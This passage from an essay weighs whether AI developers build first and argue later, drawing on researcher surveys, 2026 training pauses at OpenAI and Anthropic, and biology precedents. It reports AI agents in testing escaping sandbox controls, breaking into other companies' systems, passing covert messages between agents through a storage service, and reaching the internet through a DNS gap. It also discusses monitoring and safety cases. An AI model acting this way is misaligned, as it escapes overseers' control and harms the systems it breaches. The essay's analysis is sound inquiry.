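The excerpt confirms what the essay suggested, that Karp finds Oppenheimer useful as a symbol of scientists working with the state and that the argument about rivals works equally well with a different quotation or none.

### Other executives and investors

Clear uses of the 1954 remark by leading AI developers other than Hinton and Karp are hard to find. More may exist in rarely transcribed podcasts, talks and interviews. But in published statements, executives and investors more often compare AI with the bomb than use Oppenheimer's explanation for going along with one.

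Technical sweetness motivates the person who feels it, but it gives investors, governments and the public no reason to accept a risk. An executive who said he was building something dangerous because the design was beautiful would be admitting that he had put his own enjoyment ahead of other people's safety. Competition with a rival, or the claim that the technology is coming anyway, at least sounds like a reason other people could share. Hinton could admit to the attraction more easily because in 2015 he was a researcher talking about his own curiosity.

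The investor Erik Torenberg (2026) came close to the second half of the remark, without quoting it, in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. He published it on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of Anthropic's AI. Torenberg asks readers to imagine that a private company, McBombalds, had invented the atomic bomb in 1945. Its chief, Oppenheimer, offers President Truman two bombs but keeps control of a switch that disarms them near cities.

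Torenberg thinks it is reasonable to wish that nobody had invented nuclear weapons or superhuman AI. But he argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic's chief executive believes, the company already has such a weapon. The choice is then "no longer whether to build such weapons" but whom to trust with them. He calls any criticism that ignores this question "pointless".

Like Oppenheimer's remark, Torenberg's argument puts building first and debate about what to do with the result second. Torenberg treats the question of whether to build as settled, but it can be settled only for systems that already exist. Laboratories are still deciding whether to train the next ones.

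Torenberg also says that the use of the bomb and the arms race became inevitable "once the technology was built". Altman's sentence treats the building itself as inevitable, which excuses the builder. In Torenberg's account, the decision to build matters most because inevitability begins only afterwards. Oppenheimer had said something similar to Gordon Gray. Someone who accepted this account could use it to urge people to debate the next system before it exists, but Torenberg uses it to argue that the US government should have control.

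In September 2026 the business commentator Scott Galloway objected to private control of AI for a different reason. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, he asked whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He complained that a few AI companies take enormous profits while the public carries the risk. His warning is about ownership and does not involve the builders' curiosity.

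| Statement | Words of Oppenheimer's that it uses | Main argument | Nearest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to Metz, 2019 | The 1945 speech, in paraphrase | Technology is inevitable | Excuse, with a tone of endorsement |
| Karp, essay, 2023 | The 1954 remark without its hedge, and the 1947 lecture on sin | Adversaries will proceed | Endorsement |
| Karp and Zamiska, book, 2025 | One clause of the 1954 remark, and the 1947 lecture | Engineers should serve the nation | Endorsement, though the book condemns building without a purpose |
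| Karp and Zamiska, excerpt, 2025 | A reported comment at the first atomic test | Adversaries will proceed | None, since the remark does not appear |
| Torenberg, 2026 | None of his words on building | The weapon already exists | None, though it puts the argument after the building |
| Galloway, 2026 | None | Private profit, public risk | None, though it is a warning about ownership |

Only Karp's essay and the book use the words "technically sweet", and both present the man who said them favorably. Oppenheimer and the other scientists at Los Alamos felt the attraction of the work, but the government paid for the bomb and decided what to do with it. Altman and Karp, by contrast, run companies that can act on the attraction, raise the money and sell the result. An executive who quotes the remark therefore has more power than Oppenheimer had to act on the temptation it describes, or to refuse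 it.

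## What AI researchers say in surveys, and when AI companies stopped or went ahead

Hinton, Altman and Karp chose their words for reporters and readers, and they may not be typical of the people who build AI. Surveys cover thousands of researchers, and company decisions show what developers did when a model both worked and alarmed them. If Oppenheimer's remark describes AI developers, we would expect them to have gone ahead with whatever was technically sweet and argued about what to do with it only after it worked.

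### How much harm researchers expect

In October 2023 Katja Grace, of the forecasting group AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 percent of those they invited took part. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Some respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or to disempower the human species just as severely and permanently. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean about 16 percent. Others estimated how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so the second probability should be lower than the first. Respondents evidently had no settled figure in mind. But between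 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

Most were hopeful all the same. About 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. The assumption removes the argument that slowing down would give a rival the lead, yet about two-thirds still did not choose slower progress.

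These answers are three years old, and researchers might well choose differently today. At the time, respondents expected it to take until 2047 for machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that the proof, along with evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, had alarmed many AI researchers and made calls to slow down more urgent.

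In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 70 percent opposed a halt on research aimed at AGI that would last until AGI could be fully controlled. Such a halt would reverse the order in Oppenheimer's remark, because people would have to learn to control AGI before building it. But someone could oppose it without wanting to build first and argue later, since a halt looks pointless to a person who thinks the danger is far away. About 76 percent of the respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

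Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *Visions, values, voices* (O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025). Just over half thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, a much larger share than among the British public. Because the sample is so large, this is the best evidence that AI researchers generally believe in what they are doing.

A smaller survey suggests that many experts have not examined the arguments about AI risk closely. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of one of the basic arguments for expecting AI to be dangerous, "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resist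 being switched off.

### What the surveys leave out

Grace and colleagues asked researchers what they expected and preferred, but neither that survey nor the AAAI panel's asked why they did the work. The figures therefore cannot show whether curiosity or the beauty of a design keeps anyone in the field.

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may keep working because she thinks the benefits are worth the risk, because she thinks her own project has nothing to do with it, because she needs the salary, or because she finds the problem too interesting to leave. She would give the same answers to Grace's survey in each case, but only the last reason is the one in Oppenheimer's remark.

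The results count against reading Oppenheimer's remark to mean that researchers do not think about consequences until their work succeeds. If that were true, they would have had trouble answering these questions in 2023, before AGI existed, and would not have divided so evenly over speed. Researchers do not always act on their opinions, however. Hinton told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected AI to be misused, but he continued to work on it.

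The results also depend on who took part. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published recently, so they probably missed anyone who had left the field on moral grounds, as Rotblat left Los Alamos. Also, few people who publish at conferences decide which models the largest companies train.

To test Oppenheimer's remark, a survey would need to separate the appeal of the work from belief in its value. It could ask researchers whether they had ever continued a project they thought would probably do harm, and why. Some would not answer honestly, because few people like to admit enjoying something dangerous.

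The case of an OpenAI researcher who posts under the alias Joe shows how much concern and conduct can differ. In September 2026 he wrote that a divide between AI safety researchers and cybersecurity experts could "cause great harm to the world". He had missed his sister's wedding to help clean up after AI agents that had broken into websites. *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some people criticised him for asking for sympathy while building the technology that caused the trouble. He might answer that somebody has to make the technology safe, but this would explain only why he works on safety, not why his company builds the models.

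### Promises made in advance

Companies leave a better record than individuals because they announce decisions with dates and reasons. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that can be checked against Oppenheimer's claim that people build first and argue about what to do only after they succeed.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause on its own | Its models had advanced for more than two years under the commitment |
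| August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | Its models had broken into another company's systems, and an unreleased model seemed to have dangerous hacking skills |
| September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models, until 1 October | An agent in training had reached the internet |
| November | OpenAI describes safety reviews between stages of a model's development | Both incidents |
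| November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | No incident, according to its chief executive |
| December | Both companies disclose that their models have found weaknesses in cryptography | The models had found them |

Both companies had debated what to do long before these events. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, dates mostly from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached a level of danger it called Critical. Scientists at Los Alamos had no such agreement about when to stop, and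 Rotblat had to decide for himself.

These policies are good evidence against treating the remark as a law, since the companies wrote them while the dangers were still mostly hypothetical. But a promise to pause requires nothing of a company until a model reaches the threshold. The promise became harder to keep as models improved, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world might end up less safe.

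In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited this decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's main complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably had different reasons for signing.

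In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a defender of Anthropic used numbers to illustrate the company's reasoning. If a company thinks things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

The calculation is right only if the company is certain to be first. If it has an even chance of being first, continuing gives an average of 70 percent. If its presence in the race also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both figures by ten points, the average falls to 60 percent and the company gains nothing by continuing. This could well happen, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The calculation also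 leaves out a slowdown by all the companies together, which the same commenter says Anthropic would prefer.

### OpenAI stops in August and September

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, about a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model's abilities exceeded OpenAI's controls, and during limited use inside the company it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

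Earlier that month, in a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the models wrote files to an internal service for storing software components, used those files as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate, and reached the internet through the same service. OpenAI noticed when the service became unstable, and later called the incident a "warning shot".

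On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its newest models, which it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns.

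OpenAI had written its framework for this situation. The company had made its argument in advance, and it paused when a model seemed to reach the threshold. Oppenheimer's committee did the opposite in 1951, when a technical success led it to drop its objections and support the programme.

But the pause did not lead OpenAI to reconsider whether to build Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then set out the stronger safeguards required at that level. It was arguing about "what to do about it", in Oppenheimer's phrase, and decided to release the model with more protection.

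OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself because, as Axios reports, many of the concerns in it had been theoretical in 2023. That is a sensible reason to revise a policy, but the company was changing the rules just after a model had reached the framework's highest level. Whether the rules became stricter or looser matters more than the timing, and OpenAI did tighten its requirements for training and testing that autumn.

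Anthropic took the opposite position in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. A company can prepare such a report before training or releasing a model, so this is a way of arguing before going ahead. Its weakness is that Anthropic judged its own safeguards while having the most to gain from continuing.

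OpenAI's second stop showed how an argument made in advance can fail. On 20 September an agent was searching a stored copy of the web for a training task. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the run, according to 日本時事新聞.

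OpenAI had a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training was safe. According to an OpenAI report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the case assumed that the model had no way onto the live internet and that OpenAI's monitoring would catch any attempt that got through. The first assumption was wrong, and although the monitoring did catch the model, it was slow to do so. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models.

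This gives some support to the view that builders cannot settle everything beforehand. OpenAI learned about the gap because a capable agent found it. The 1949 committee had faced the same difficulty with the Super, which only a full test could settle. But OpenAI had written down its assumptions, so it could see at once which part of its argument had failed, an advantage that someone who waits until after the success to argue does not have.

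The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had added two independent layers of blocking. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Lawmakers and experts were pressing the company to slow down, but President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

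### Reviews between stages

After the September incident, OpenAI tried to make it routine to argue about safety before going ahead. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

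OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet depend on a model's good behaviour. It can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

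As 日本時事新聞 describes the stages, the first review takes place after a model already exists. By then the company has spent the money and knows what the model can do, which makes the model harder to give up. Research itself can also be dangerous, since the agents that escaped in July and September were all in testing or training. OpenAI's call for documentation before training continues partly addresses this objection. But it applies to continuing a run, and a company can write the documentation without asking whether it should build a more capable model.

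The reviewers are also OpenAI's own staff, overseen by a committee of the board of the foundation that controls the company. In that respect they are more like a laboratory's own safety office than Oppenheimer's GAC of 1949, which did not work for Los Alamos and could advise the government against building the weapon at all.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment, which means how reliably it does what its developers intend.

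Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei was willing to postpone the training further. Of the 2026 decisions, this is the clearest case of a company stopping before it had built something dangerous, because Anthropic had not yet trained the model. The decision came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so investors could have objected to the cost.

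Amodei's account of his own career also differs from Oppenheimer's remark. He says he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and soon asked himself "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He concluded that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so he should ask "how" to build it as well as "whether". If this is accurate, he argued with himself long before his technology succeeded. But he is recalling this twelve years later, and the reasons he recalls support his company. He also spends much more of the essay on how to build AI than on whether to.

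He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because of its benefits, and because he believes it can be safe. If Anthropic ever stopped believing AI can be safe, he writes, "we would stop". This is a stronger commitment than Oppenheimer's remark allows for, although Anthropic would decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

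Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he said this was probably a slight underestimate.

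The two figures measure different things. Anthropic is delaying one training run by six weeks, but its researchers are still running experiments, and the methods they find can go into the model when training starts. A delay that does not stop research therefore slows overall progress only a little. Amodei has reason to count the weeks because Anthropic loses that time against its competitors, but the public has more reason to care about the figure in days.

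Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. He estimated that keeping this up during a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A short wait has a larger effect here because it repeats with each new model and interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

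That process is already under way. Kahn reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably because Anthropic was using AI to automate it. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 percent increase to a tripling. Anthropic did not let METR examine how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which an outsider would most want to know when judging whether the company had slowed down.

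A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be spending the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if that were true, an employee would probably expose it. Neither had evidence about Anthropic's schedule. This will be easier to settle in January if the company says when it started training and what it had improved by then.

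The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei says that Anthropic leads a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices push other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this strategy has Anthropic racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well, and that its safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Both critics were asking Amodei to reconsider whether to build, at least for now, a question he thinks he has answered.

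### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They said each had made its discovery separately while testing models. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

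Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). As in Oppenheimer's remark, the technical success came before the argument about what to do with it. The companies had the results before anyone outside could argue about whether to look for them, and the argument is now about whom to tell, how much to publish and how quickly everyone else can change their systems.

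The comparison with the bomb is imperfect, though. The weaknesses existed before the models found them, and a hostile government might have found them too, or might already have. Cryptographers look for flaws on purpose because a system is safer if its defenders find them first. Nobody can decide whether to publish a particular flaw before discovering it, but people can agree beforehand on rules for handling flaws in general. Security researchers have long done so by warning those affected before they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they told the government first.

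Anthropic had made a different decision five days earlier, when it published four papers of results that its AI had found on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the newer standards. One of them described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it did not break the American standards, but they expected the attack to improve. Anthropic withheld the other discovery, presumably because it concerned systems that people were already relying on.

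The two companies' separate discoveries are the best recent evidence for the replacement argument. If one had declined to test its model this way, the other would still have found weaknesses. But OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals with models of similar strength, so the case shows only that neither could have prevented the discovery alone. It does not show what would have happened if both had trained less capable models. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the companies can expect to keep their methods to themselves for about that long.

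## Fields where scientists argued before they built

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and each company decided alone. Biologists have gone further twice. In 1974 they stopped a new kind of experiment worldwide until they could agree on safety rules, and since 2024 a group of them has been trying to ensure that nobody ever builds mirror-image bacteria. Both cases are evidence against the idea that a technically attractive project always goes ahead. But a Chinese scientist edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, although most of his field thought nobody should.

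### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was one of the first to make it, and some of his genes came from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg had not planned to put his DNA into bacteria, but he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he held off.

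Berg had made something technically sweet and then stopped, contrary to the pattern Oppenheimer described. Other scientists carried on, and by summer 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it still worked. This first cloning experiment alarmed several scientists at a conference that year, and they asked the president of the National Academy of Sciences to act. He turned to Berg for advice.

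In April 1974 Berg met a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a letter published in *Science* that July, they asked researchers to stop recombinant DNA work until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists concluded that the work should proceed under strict guidelines, which ended the halt after about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of the research, issued its guidelines in July 1976.

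NIH assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and exit showers. For some experiments it also required weakened bacteria, of which on average only one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the subject, but NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

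The scientists had delayed the work and made it safer, but they never meant to abandon it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, three months before NIH issued its guidelines. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), a study in the Journal of the History of Biology, describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes that was present from the field's early days.

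Oppenheimer's remark partly fits this case. The letter came a year after the first cloning experiment, and the debate at Asilomar was mostly about how to continue. But unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, the biologists stopped work while they argued.

Distillations, a history of science magazine, recounts a television interview in which another biologist warned that the technique could lead to "genetic engineering of people". Berg worried that the public outcry would deprive scientists of a chance to understand human genetics. He declined to answer when asked whether he had any regrets. He later said that the field's success might owe much to its early caution.

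### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

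Some biologists wanted to build mirror bacteria, partly out of curiosity and partly because the cells might manufacture useful drugs. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so medicines made from them could last longer. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

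In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Some of them had held creating the bacteria as a long-term goal. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that most of them had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose major risks, but became "deeply concerned" after a detailed analysis.

They argued that the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, so an ordinary cut could lead to a fatal infection. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might not be able to eat them. They could then spread like an invasive species and infect people, animals and crops. The scientists thought the bacteria could find enough food, because some common nutrients have no left- or right-handed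 form.

Adamala and colleagues also considered whether precautions could make the work acceptable. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and another scientist could remove it fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect only some places. The benefits were also limited, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

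In the 2024 paper "Confronting risks of mirror life," scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were not extraordinarily dangerous. They recommended that funders refuse to support such work and that governments consider restricting a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome. They did not want new limits on research into individual mirror molecules.

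Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked toward mirror cells herself, and she gave up the project even though she thought it could succeed. She told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that building a mirror cell no longer depended on breakthroughs that might never happen, and that she could list the steps needed.

Two of the authors later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, another meeting took place at Asilomar. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have since said they will not fund attempts to create it, and UNESCO's bioethics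 committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

These are mostly statements and funding decisions. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland in February 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium. A funder's refusal also does little to stop somebody who wants to cause harm. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises this objection to relying on agreements among legitimate researchers.

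Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. According to Smithsonian magazine, he thinks mirror-image research could produce enzymes that break down plastics. At a workshop in September 2025, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker suggested a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating organism. Others said significant evidence about the threat was lacking.

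Mirror bacteria are the best counterexample to Oppenheimer's claim that people argue "only after" their technical success, because the people who wanted to build them argued first and stopped. But biologists have not yet had to refuse a mirror cell that they know how to build. Glickstein and four colleagues at the research organisation RAND estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years. The GAC also argued early, in 1949, but dropped its objections to the hydrogen bomb when a good design appeared.

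The biologists have one advantage over the GAC. They are trying to keep the necessary components out of reach, so that even a technically sweet design would be hard to carry out.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA, to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a reliable way to prevent a father from passing it on, so the girls had little to gain. The editing also risked unintended changes to their DNA that they could pass on to their children.

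Scientists and ethicists had argued about heritable genome editing well in advance. In October 2015, UN News (2015) reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee wanted to allow changes to the human genome only for medical reasons and "without enacting modifications for descendants". That December, an international summit of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed.

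He went ahead in secret. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. The court also convicted two colleagues. His university had already dismissed him, and a third edited child had been born by then.

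When He Jiankui announced the births of the gene-edited babies, he told the Associated Press that society would decide what to do next. Oppenheimer described a similar order, in which scientists build first and argue afterward, but society had already been discussing this question for years. David Baltimore, who had helped write the 1974 letter, chaired the 2018 summit in Hong Kong where He defended his work. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

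The consensus failed to prevent the births, but it gave other scientists a clear standard by which to condemn him. His prison sentence was a warning to anyone who might copy him. A World Health Organization committee later advised that it would be "irresponsible at this time" for anyone to proceed with clinical use, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing*.

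### Lovely's case against inevitability

Garrison Lovely's 2025 Guardian article begins with Altman's claim that technology happens because it is possible. In the extract on his newsletter, Obsolete, Lovely gives the usual defence of building AGI, which is that it would be very useful, together with the race argument. He also mentions "effective accelerationists", a Silicon Valley movement whose manifesto compares technological progress to a ratchet that turns only one way.

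Lovely replies that technology results from "deliberate human choices" made under powerful pressures, and that people can shape those pressures and have done so before. He concludes that no technology is inevitable, even one as tempting as AGI.

The biological cases support the first part of Lovely's argument, that a technology does not get built just because it is possible. Berg, Adamala and their colleagues were free to continue and chose not to. But defenders of AGI usually also point to its usefulness and to competition from rivals, so Lovely needs cases in which people resisted those pressures too. The recombinant DNA halt shows that people can postpone something useful, and the mirror bacteria case shows that they can give up something whose main benefits are available in other ways.

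An essay from the Hoover Institution names Lovely as one side of a misleading choice between machines and humans. It argues that AI is already widely used and that its meaning will depend on the uses people design. That is a fair point about existing AI, but Lovely is asking whether companies should build something much more capable, which people could refuse to do while still using today's systems.

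### Which conditions made restraint possible

The table compares the three biological cases with advanced AI at the time when somebody had to decide whether to go ahead.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Edited babies, 2018 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small field with one main funder | Many laboratories and clinics | A few groups, none known to be trying now | A few leading companies, with others months behind |
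| Cost | Low | Low | Very high | Very high for the leaders, lower for imitators |
| Commercial reward | Promising but years away | Uncertain | Small | Very large and immediate |
| Ease of detection | Fair, since scientists published | Poor until the births | Fair, if suppliers report unusual orders | Easy to see data centres, hard to see what runs in them |
| Clarity of the danger | Unclear, later found minimal | Clear, to particular children | Severe if the analysis is right | Disputed |

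Scientists' restraint evidently did not depend on clear danger. Biologists stopped in 1974 when they were unsure of the risks, while He Jiankui went ahead in 2018 despite plain objections. Restraint did not require high costs either, since recombinant DNA work was cheap. High costs do help with mirror bacteria, because building them would take years of expensive work that others could interrupt.

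Money mattered more. In 1974 most scientists working on recombinant DNA depended on NIH, which could cut off funding to anyone who broke its rules, and they gave up little income by waiting. He Jiankui had raised his own funds, so no funder could stop him. Those who want to restrain work on mirror bacteria are again relying on funders, and it helps that no company depends on mirror cells for its income.

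Biologists could also separate the dangerous work from most of the benefits, which gave colleagues who wanted those benefits a reason to accept limits. NIH let scientists keep cloning genes under containment, and Adamala and colleagues recommended against creating mirror bacteria but encouraged research on mirror molecules.

The reply to Lovely is that AI lacks the conditions that mattered most. Its developers compete for enormous revenue, raise money from investors who expect a return, and have no single funder that can restrain them. They also disagree about the danger. Governments see AI as a source of military power, so they have a reason to continue even if they are worried. In the seven months before Asilomar, Berg's colleagues did not have to fear that a rival country would gain an advantage over theirs.

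This reply is strong against voluntary restraint but weaker against restraint by governments. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they need large data centres, which are harder to hide than He Jiankui's clinic. The essay Keep the Future Human argues that hard limits on AI's general capability would need less international cooperation than people think. It also proposes separating powerful AI tools from a "successor species", the kind of separation that worked in biology.

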